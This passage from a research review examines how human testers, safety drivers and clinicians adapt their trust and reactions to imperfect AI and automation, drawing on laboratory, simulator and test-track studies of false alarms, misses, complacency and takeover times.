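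Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether it succeeded. Neither assumption is safe in a test, where engineers update the software and a tester may never find out whether a distant blob was real. Their model can still illustrate what could happen after an update. Suppose a tester has completed 100 tasks with a system that is right 70% of the time, and engineers then raise its reliability to 95%. With the weights and starting values above, 20 more tasks raise the tester's trust only from 0.49 to 0.54, because that trust still largely reflects the old software's performance. A newcomer who saw only those 20 tasks would have a trust of 0.83.

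Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people's reliance on automation when the system is too complex to understand fully, as a neural network is. They distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation when they shouldn't, from disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, and calibration should protect people from both errors.

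Calibrated trust is the goal for ordinary users, but in a test it can also hide errors. A semantic driver who has correctly learned that small blobs are rarely real no longer reacts to the phantoms that the test was supposed to reveal. A driver might also trust the network about as much as it deserves overall, but trust its faint detections too little and its pictures of an empty road too much.

### What each kind of tester can learn

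A single measure of trust can't separate these cases. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting on a warning, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions while there is no warning. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are true, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences in which there is nothing to report. False alarms reduce the positive predictive value, and misses reduce the negative predictive value.

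A semantic driver gets plenty of information about the first of these values and little about the second. A phantom often vanishes within a second, which shows the driver that it was false. The driver usually learns of a missed pedestrian only through an intervention, and interventions happened about once every 11 minutes in the first campaign. Phantoms were probably much more frequent, because the network had been trained so briefly. The driver should therefore learn to discount false alarms long before learning much about misses.

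The driver may also come to overestimate how many blobs are false alarms. A driver who ignores a blob and sees nothing happen will probably conclude that it was a phantom, even if it was a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement. Each such mistake encourages the driver to ignore the next blob.

A safety driver's job is to notice when the car is about to do something dangerous and take over. Suppose a car brakes late at ten crossings and would stop in time at nine of them. A safety driver who takes over at all ten never finds out that nine takeovers were unnecessary. One who waits sees the car stop in time at nine crossings and may wait even longer next time. The cautious driver is recorded as intervening ten times and the patient driver perhaps once, although the car is the same. Small initial differences between safety drivers could therefore grow with experience, because only those who wait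 get evidence that waiting is safe.

Experience can also make a safety driver intervene sooner. Someone who knows that the car fails at a particular junction may take over before it has done anything wrong, which adds an intervention to the record. They may instead make a small steering correction that conceals the error. Signal detection theory predicts a lower criterion for intervening where the driver has seen the car fail and a higher one where the driver has seen it recover, so it doesn't determine whether experience will make a driver intervene sooner or later.

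| Tester | AI error | What experience can teach | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic driver | False alarm | Which blobs usually vanish | Less sudden braking, but also less braking for faint pedestrians |
| Semantic driver | Miss | Where interventions tend to happen | Slower driving in those places |
| Safety driver | False alarm | That the car brakes for nothing and then drives on | Fewer takeovers when the car brakes |
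| Safety driver | Miss | Where the car fails, or that it usually recovers | Earlier takeovers or small corrections if it fails, later takeovers if it recovers |
| Person deciding with AI advice | False alarm | That the AI's warnings are often wrong | More rejected warnings, including correct ones |
| Person deciding with AI advice | Miss | That the AI overlooks things | More searching where the AI reported nothing |

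The last two rows apply only if the person eventually learns the right answer. A radiologist may have to wait for further tests to find out whether an AI's mark was correct, and may never hear the result. Without that information, the radiologist can learn how often the AI disagrees with them, but not how often it is wrong.

### People are not ideal observers

People are not the good statisticians that these predictions assume. When one answer becomes more likely or more valuable, people move their criterion in the right direction but usually not far enough, as Landy notes in reviewing studies that go back to the 1960s. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same pattern in about 200 people in each of five conditions, some of which changed what participants expected and others what they stood to gain. Landy adds that people are particularly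 bad at choosing a criterion when the target is very rare, as in the example where only 5 blobs in 100 are real pedestrians.

A weaker form of the prediction still holds. The ideal criterion in that example, with d′ = 2, is about 2.5 if both mistakes are equally bad. A driver who starts at 1 and moves only halfway to the ideal cuts needless stops from 15 to 4 per 100 blobs, but ignores 40% of pedestrians instead of 16%. That change would be easy to see in a test record, even though the driver's criterion is still far from ideal.

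The shortfall may be largest for faint blobs. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, both people with autism and the comparison group set criteria further from the ideal when the images had less contrast. This is probably because the formula divides ln(β) by d′, so the ideal criterion moves further when the blobs are harder to tell apart. If d′ were 1 instead of 2, an ideal driver who considered both mistakes equally bad would ignore more than 99% of the real pedestrians in the example. A human driver whose criterion moves less than the ideal will brake needlessly more often but hit fewer people.

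*Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (2017) notes that people tend to underuse base rates they read as numbers, but that several studies found them sensitive to base rates they learned through experience. Testers who spend hours with a network learn from experience, so telling a new tester that 95% of small blobs are phantoms might change their braking less than a few hours of driving would.

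People also give recent events extra weight. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, had ten people sort tilted ellipses into two categories and told them the right answer after each trial. The participants came close to the best criterion but kept adjusting it even after long training. For most of them, the best-fitting model was a running average in which older examples gradually lose their influence. They were learning what each category looked like, not how common it was, so applying the result to phantoms is partly a guess. If it does apply, a semantic driver who has just ignored a real pedestrian should brake at almost anything for a while and then relax again. Habits learned on an old network should also fade faster than Guo and Yang's model predicts, because that model gives early and recent failures equal weight.

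The evidence for a clean separation between compliance and reliance is weaker. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with 60 students, false alarms also reduced reliance, so people who had learned to doubt a system's warnings became less willing to trust it when it gave none. A semantic driver who reacted the same way would ignore more blobs and also drive more cautiously when the screen showed an empty road. This could help explain why Kowol and colleagues wrote about ignored false alarms in one paper and hidden misses in the next, since drivers who saw many false alarms could have become wary of both the blobs and the empty road.

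## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, misses and rare errors

In a desk experiment, the experimenter sets how often the automation makes mistakes and knows the right answer on every trial, which makes it possible to test the predictions of signal detection theory. Kowol and colleagues could not do this because nobody counted their network's phantom detections. The participants in the desk experiments were not testers, since the researchers were studying them rather than the automation. Most were students, though some were cadets, pathologists or radiologists.

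### False alarms and misses at the same error rate

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place and pressed a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. One group worked without help, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. Over 80 trials, one of these had 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other had 32 misses and no false alarms. The 80 trials took 40 minutes, and after each one the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had answered correctly.

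The first faulty alarm never missed a gauge fault, but only 40 of its 72 alarms were true. The second gave no false alarms, but it missed a fault in 32 of the 72 cases where it stayed silent.

| Alarm | Time to report a fault when the alarm was right | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
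| Misses only | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose alarm was always right, and they did worse than students who had no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before answering. But they also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so the checking was not very effective. Misses did not slow responses to alarms, and students with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the faults it missed.

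Signal detection theory suggests that people who meet many false alarms should raise their response criterion. In this experiment, sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did not. The false alarms seem to have made the students worse at judging the gauge, not just more reluctant to report a fault. But each group had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the criterion.

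The joystick control of the students with false alarms suffered even when the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge when they could have ignored it. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the students with misses and 98 and 131 for the two groups without a faulty alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar effect of false alarms on reliance, as did Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. In that study of people flying a simulated drone, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

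Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends, or altogether. People may then decide that the system is bad overall, without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. A semantic driver, who sees the phantoms but not the misses, might do the same.

The experiment provides only limited evidence of adaptation. Dixon and colleagues told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect, and they compared groups instead of early and late trials. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from the instructions rather than from exposure to the errors.

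Misses are sometimes more harmful than false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a flying task while an alert warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. When the alert gave more false warnings, the pilots complied less but flew better, and misses did more harm than false warnings. This may be because a false warning about an aircraft that passes fairly close still gives a pilot useful information, unlike a false alarm about a healthy gauge. The same may be true of a neural network's errors. A driver may learn to ignore flickering patches of colour on an empty road but still slow down when the network labels a signpost at the kerb as a person.

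*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid has to be to help. Below about 70%, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Both alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were only 60% reliable. The one prone to false alarms fits the estimate, but the one prone to misses fits less well, because students using it detected faults about as well and as quickly as students without an alarm. The 70% is an average over different tasks and kinds of error, and it assumes that people can do the task unaided, which a semantic driver cannot.

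### Matching the alarm rate or ignoring alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) studied how often people respond to alarms when 25%, 50% or 75% of them are true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to about 75% of alarms when 75% were true. The rest tended to respond to nearly all alarms when 75% were true and to almost none when 25% were.

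Matching feels sensible, but it gives poor results for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. With 75% true alarms, a person who responds to a random 75% is right in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of cases. Responding to every alarm would be right in 75%. The loss could be serious for a semantic driver. If 5 of every 100 blobs on the screen are real pedestrians and the driver brakes for a random 5 blobs, the driver will ignore 95% of the pedestrians. Real drivers would do better than this because they can use a blob's size and steadiness, but their braking would still become rare.

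In four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found much less matching. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. When participants could not check alarms, most either responded to at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. They ignored that many only when half or fewer were true. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But participants began to ignore alarms again when their other task became harder.

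These results conflict with those of Bliss and colleagues, and the way researchers summarise behaviour may be part of the reason. An average over a whole session can hide adaptation. If someone responds to every alarm in the first half of a session and to none in the second, their overall response rate is 50%. This looks like matching if half the alarms were true, even though the person stopped responding halfway through.

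A semantic driver cannot check whether a blob is real either, so Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that a driver who sees mostly phantoms may almost completely stop reacting to small blobs. Safety drivers and radiologists can check warnings, so they will probably dismiss fewer true ones as long as they have time to look.

### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people worked on a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch these themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high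 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. They seem to have checked less once they got used to a consistent routine. Tiredness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had worked for the same length of time.

A follow-up with 12 people moved the automated display from one side of the screen to the centre. The routine detected 87.5% of malfunctions for half of the participants, while its detection rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other half. The participants with constant reliability again monitored poorly, so the display's earlier position does not fully explain the missed failures.

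These findings apply most directly to safety drivers, who have to catch the AI's misses. A safety driver who spends weeks with one version of the software resembles the participants with constant reliability, though only loosely, because a self-driving car's reliability also varies with the street and the weather. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, the participants detected failures very well whether or not reliability was constant. This is encouraging for safety drivers who only have to watch, but less so for those who also take notes or operate a test computer. A shift in a prototype car also lasts much longer than the half-hour sessions at a desk.

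People with a single task can also rely too little on automation. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present with the help of an aid that had a d′ of 3, which is fairly high. Although the aid also reported how certain it was, participants used its advice poorly, and each person working with it gained much less than two people gain by working together. The results may differ from those of the complacency experiments because people rely on automation mainly when they are short of attention. With only one task, they may prefer their own judgement even when the machine's is better.

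### Rare targets

As an AI improves, its testers have fewer errors to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, the volunteers often gave up sooner than it normally took to find one.

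If testers missed an AI's errors at the same rates, the test record would exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an update reduces the share of scenes with an error from 10% to 1%. In 1,000 scenes, the old version makes 100 errors and the testers find 84. The new version makes 10 and they find 7. Recorded errors fall by a factor of 12, but actual errors fall by a factor of 10. Most engineers would probably accept this small distortion. The greater concern is that testers miss 3 of the 10 remaining errors, which may include the most dangerous ones.

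Fleck and Mitroff (2007) doubted that people really fail to see rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The participants had apparently got into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the key too soon. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder pictures that looked more like real luggage, people went on missing rare targets even though they could correct themselves. The size of the effect seems to depend on how hard the search is. A radiologist can go back to an image, but a safety driver who realises a second too late that the car has not detected a cyclist may be unable to correct the mistake.

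### Errors at the start of a session

Guo and Yang's trust model gives each new event less influence as experience builds up, so if an AI performs badly at first, people should trust it less for some time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. They found that people changed how carefully they verified its advice, and that errors affected them more strongly than good performance did.

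Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) changed an aid's reliability partway through an experiment. Participants classified underwater vessels into six types and could accept or reject the aid's answer. For some participants, the aid was right 75% of the time throughout, and they accepted its advice more often as the experiment went on. For others, its reliability changed between 55% and 95%. When reliability started low and then rose, people accepted the aid's advice only a little more often. When it started high and then fell, they cut back more sharply. In a later experiment with aids that were 60% or 90% reliable, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) found that people used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

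The effect of an early error also depends on whether the person notices it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared how people with and without knowledge of insects used a system that identified insects in images. Early errors lowered the knowledgeable participants' trust for the rest of the session. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they could not recognise its errors. Professional testers are more like the knowledgeable group, so their first hours with a new AI may have an unusually strong influence on how they treat it later.

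### Image readers with AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these experiments on medical images, used an AI that made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimates beside the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many errors in the rest.

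The AI helped overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To count harmful cases, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common genetic test. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), a pathologist who had been on the correct side alone moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice from the AI. In 29 cases, a pathologist corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

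The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 cases include many in which this kind of error was impossible, because the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody made both rounds of estimates without the AI. A pathologist whose estimate drifted from 27% to 23% for reasons unrelated to the AI would count as misled if the true value was above 25% and the AI's estimate was below it.

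Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer, compared with 0.55 for the pathologist's own earlier estimate. The missing comparison group is a problem here too, because a second look at an image would tend to move a poor first estimate towards the truth. The AI's estimate was often close to the truth, so it would appear to have some weight even if a pathologist had ignored it.

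In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

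These effects look much larger than the 7% in the pathology experiment, but Dratsch and colleagues report the radiologists' accuracy on images with wrong advice, whereas Rosbach and colleagues report harmful changes as a share of all images. The pathologists had also judged every image two weeks earlier, which may have made them more independent, though they could have forgotten their first judgments by then.

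Neither experiment shows adaptation directly, because they compare people with and without AI advice, or with right and wrong advice, and do not follow the same person's responses to similar errors over time. They do show that a tester's decision partly depends on the AI's advice. A hospital that tested an AI by counting how often radiologists disagreed with it would therefore miss many errors even on the first day, before the radiologists had time to adapt.

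### Do experts react differently?

Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. There were four experience levels, from less than 5 years to more than 15, so the predicted difference between the least and most experienced is 0.18, which is considerable given that average reliance was about 0.5. But only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, so the estimate is more informative about differences among established pathologists than about beginners.

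Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

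Military training may explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who can't do a task have little reason to stick to their own answer. The adjusted estimate takes practice scores into account, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and Horowitz also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

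The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not prevent this. It also finds that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings are compatible with the newer results if expertise reduces the effects without removing them. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost more than a third of their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

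Researchers still disagree about whether experts show automation bias at all. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found contradictory results even among studies in which the AI had the same role of suggesting one answer for the person to accept or reject. They blame poor task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users. An expert on tissue images may not know what mistakes a particular AI tends to make, and a tester may need both kinds of knowledge.

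### Low stakes and short sessions

Participants in these experiments had very little to lose from a mistake. Dixon and colleagues paid their students $9 an hour plus a bonus for good performance, and the cadets earned 0.1% of the points in a course for completing the survey. A safety driver who ignores a true warning may kill someone, so professional testers on real roads may dismiss fewer warnings than students do.

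The feedback was also often unrealistically good. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study learned within 30 seconds whether they had been right. Such feedback, which testers often lack, probably speeds up adaptation, and it prevents people from holding on to false beliefs about the alarm.

Exposure was also short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, the pathologists judged 20 images with the AI, and even the complacency experiment lasted only two hours per person, far less than Kowol and colleagues' drivers spent in the simulator. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested somewhat longer exposure. Their participants worked in a simulated warehouse on two or four days, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants relied more on both its warnings and its lack of warnings over time, and what the researchers had told them at the start about its reliability made no difference.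 Longer exposure to a mediocre aid therefore doesn't always lead people to ignore it.

No participant knew the automation the way a professional tester would. Testers may have driven with earlier versions of the software, heard colleagues describe its faults, and learned which of these the latest update is supposed to fix. They also know that the system is unfinished, which can itself affect how much they rely on it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested as when it came from one described as "still undergoing testing", while the description made little difference to the public. If testers react as the cadets did, they start out more sceptical than most participants in these experiments and have less trust to lose when the AI makes its first mistakes.

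## Repeated exposure in driving simulators and on test tracks

Most of the laboratory experiments took place at desks and lasted no more than a few hours. Some driving researchers have brought the same people back over several days, or had them face the same hazard several times in one session. Their participants were mostly ordinary drivers and students, not testers, although one group worked for a car maker.

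*Driving simulator study on long-term effects on user acceptance and behavioural adaptation* (Wörle, 2021) lists drivers' perception, performance and attitudes among the things that experience with automated driving can change. These can change separately, so a driver may come to trust a car more without taking longer to brake.

Whether a change is a problem also depends on what the driver must do. At Level 2 of the usual scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human help on the roads it is designed for. A passenger who reads in a Level 4 car is using it as intended, but a safety driver testing the same car must still watch the road constantly, as at Level 2.

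### Responding to an unannounced failure

Nkusi and colleagues had their 45 participants supervise the Level 2 car on the same city route five times, for 25 minutes each. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 had five announced handovers in every drive, for example at certain junctions or in heavy rain. About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, everyone came to a construction barricade in their lane, with a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to either and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, a driver had just under six seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barricade.

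| Response to the barricade | No earlier handovers (22 people) | Five handovers per drive (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened before the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Intervened later, at least 1.5 s from a collision | 11 | 11 |
| Came within 1.5 s of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided (included in the row above) | 2 | 1 |

People who had experienced handovers intervened significantly sooner. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with handover experience would have been faster about two times in three. The experienced group also had fewer close calls, four against eight, but a difference of that size could easily occur by chance in groups this small.

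Nkusi and colleagues think the handovers kept people aware of the system's limits and more involved in the driving. But these participants had taken control more than 20 times before they reached the barricade, so they may have been better at taking control because of that practice. The two groups were also in separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

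Nobody encountered the barricade on their first drive, so the experiment can't show whether repeated exposure made people slower. That would require measuring the *habituation effect*, the difference in outcome at the same moment between a person long exposed to the AI and one exposed for the first time. Nkusi and colleagues describe the close calls as a dangerous result of adaptation, but some newcomers might have collided with the barricade too.

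The 11 people who intervened before the sign were the safest supervisors, but in a real test their interventions would have prevented engineers from seeing whether the car would have braked. Eight of the 11 had experienced handovers, so experience with a system's limits may make safety drivers more careful but leave engineers with less evidence of what the system does when nobody intervenes.

### Where drivers look

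Participants in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. A camera-based monitor may have helped keep it stable by warning drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

The length of individual glances did seem to change. In the group without handovers, long glances away from the road became more common up to the fourth drive, while the other group changed less. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. In the fifth drive, before the barricade appeared, glances in the group without handovers became shorter again. The researchers suggest that participants knew it was their last session and expected something unusual, which would mean they had adapted to the experiment as well as to the car.

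Longer glances can be dangerous even if the total time spent looking away stays the same. Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time and a hazard appears at a random moment. If every glance away lasts one second, the average delay before the driver can see the hazard is

0.20 × 0.5 s = 0.1 s

If every glance lasts three seconds, the average delay is 0.3 seconds. The longest delay is three seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres, half the distance between the sign and the barricade. A test that records only the share of time spent looking at the road would miss this change.

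The clearest reports of declining attention come from studies of cars that don't require the driver's attention. L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 and Level 4 driving, used a simulator to study repeated use because the real systems were still prototypes, not safe enough for such a study on the road. The project's paper *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* reports that drivers came to trust the system more and felt less need to monitor it. They gave the road less attention and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that needed both hands. Level 3 drivers are allowed to do this, so the finding is weak evidence that a safety driver would do the same against instructions.

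Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary (2021), in *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles*, found a similar change on a track. Eight people travelled about 40 km on a rural road at AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground, on two occasions a week apart. They could use Level 4 automation or drive themselves. The car encountered roadworks, a slow vehicle and other traffic, in situations meant to show what it could do. On the second occasion, participants spent more time looking away from the road and sooner turned to activities such as reading. They were exhilarated the first time and more neutral the second.

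Their answers about safety changed much less. Five of the eight had already called the car safe on the first occasion and the other three quite safe, which left little room for improvement. An interviewer who asked only about safety might have concluded that the participants had hardly adapted. Eight people are too few to estimate how large such a change usually is, but the study suggests that a person's first session with an automated car may be a poor guide to the second.

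### How trust develops

In the group without handovers, trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell slightly during the breaks of one or two days. Both changes became smaller with experience, which fits Guo and Yang's model, where each new event has less effect on trust. Participants with handovers trusted the car less overall. In both groups, trust fell after the barricade.

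Trust can also rise before the main measurements begin. In a 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points in one session. Average trust rose by about 4 points after a five-minute briefing and by another 11 after a short practice drive, then fell by less than 1 point over the 15-minute main drive. That drive ended with the car ahead braking too hard for the automation to cope, and this emergency may have cancelled out a rise earlier in the drive. Even so, researchers who started measuring after the practice drive would have missed nearly all of the increase.

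One version of the briefing gave only basic instructions, another explained how the system worked, and a third concentrated on its limits. Which version participants received made no detectable difference to how much their trust grew. Participants whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.30), so differences in trust growth account for only about 9% of the variation in mind-wandering. It is also unclear which caused which. The researchers asked about mind-wandering only after the emergency, when participants who had reacted slowly might have been more likely to remember daydreaming.

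*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) reports a Level 3 simulator experiment with 26 students in South Korea. They rated their trust after a practice drive with one takeover request, and again after each of four further requests. The researchers split them into low-trust and high-trust groups by their first rating. By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale in the low-trust group and by 0.69 in the high-trust group. Some of the difference is probably a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a more typical one next time. But this doesn't explain why trust also rose in the high-trust group.

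A frightening event does not necessarily stop trust from growing. Nkusi and colleagues cite a study by Large and colleagues (2019), in which 49 people used a simulated automated car on five consecutive days. Their trust increased over the week even though they went through an emergency handover. They may have concluded that they could rely on the car to warn them when they needed to take over. That would be reasonable if the car always gave a warning, but not if it could fail without one.

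### Taking over after a request

The students' trust grew, but their reaction time did not change significantly over the four takeover requests. They tapped circles on a tablet until an icon and a voice told them to take over, and the researchers measured the time until they first steered, braked or accelerated. By the third request, the students were tapping more circles per second than before the first, perhaps because they trusted the car more or because they had become better at finding circles.

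A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a moderate one. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the first and fourth requests runs from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower. At 100 km/h, a car travels 13 metres in 0.47 seconds.

Every student also met the hazards in the same order: a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing the road. If people react faster to a pedestrian than to a broken-down vehicle, that difference could have hidden a slowdown caused by growing trust.

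Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers tend to respond faster if they have already experienced a takeover. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) note in *Automation Aftereffects* that practice was one of several influences, along with the time available and whether the driver was busy with another task, especially one with a hand-held device. The mean takeover time across the studies was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

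The review and the South Korean experiment are compatible. The students had already responded to one request during practice, so their first recorded takeover was their second overall. If most of the benefit comes from the first attempt, little improvement would have been left to measure.

Drivers' knowledge of the car may also affect how quickly they take over. In the Japanese experiment, the median takeover time was 2.1 seconds for people who were told how the system worked and 2.8 seconds for those told mainly about its limits. People given only basic instructions had a median of 2.7 seconds, not significantly different from either group. One of them took 22.9 seconds, which would matter a great deal on a road even though it hardly affects the median.

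Takeovers can also become slower for reasons other than a loss of vigilance, such as trouble with the controls. Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 Volvo employees use an automated traffic-jam system on a Swedish test track while playing a game on a tablet. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. Takeovers took an average of 2.91 seconds after 4.5 minutes of automation and 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes. After the longer period, however, four people released the buttons too early and had to try again. Without those four, the average after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds.

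Three of the four had the longer period last, so they may have forgotten what they had practised. They may also have been absorbed in the game and clicked the buttons as they would in an ordinary car. In either case, a different button would probably have removed most of the apparent slowdown. Similarly, when a tester intervenes slowly because they are struggling with the controls, engineers can mistake the delay for a judgement about the AI.

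### Smaller after-effects on a real track

Pipkorn and colleagues also studied *after-effects*, meaning worse driving after someone takes back control. In earlier simulator studies, people who had just used automation tended to react later to a hazard and swerve harder than people who had been driving all along. On the track, the hazard was a mock road-work zone made of cones. Participants followed a car that hid the cones until it changed lanes.

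Nobody crashed, and the participants didn't react late. When they had been driving themselves, they started steering about 3.0 seconds before the cones. After automation they started slightly earlier, at 3.4 seconds for the short period and 3.2 seconds for the long one. But they accelerated somewhat harder after automation, and their top speed near the cones was about 68 km/h instead of 65. The researchers suggest that drivers slowed down a little while they found the pedal and then hurried to catch up with the car in front.

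The lack of real motion and real danger may affect how people drive in simulators, but the takeover requests were also timed differently, so the comparison doesn't show that simulators exaggerate the problem. On the track, the request came at least five seconds before the cones came into view, so most drivers already had their hands on the wheel and the automation switched off. In the simulator studies that Pipkorn and colleagues use for comparison, the request and the hazard came at the same moment. A driver who has to find the wheel and avoid an obstacle at the same time will start steering later.

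Practice is another possible explanation. Everyone drove through the cones once for practice, once for the manual measurement, and then twice more for the measurements after automation. Drivers who already knew the route through the cones might have started steering earlier whether or not they had used automation. To separate the effect of practice from that of automation, some participants would have had to do the manual measurement last.

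The "automation" in this experiment was a person steering from the middle of the back seat. L3Pilot used a similar arrangement in real motorway traffic at up to 130 km/h, as Zerbe (2021) describes in *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles*. Using a hidden driver lets researchers study systems that are not ready for the road, but the driver may also change with practice. If the driver's lane changes become smoother over several weeks, a participant may trust the car more because it is driving better, rather than because the participant has adapted.

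### A surprise works only once

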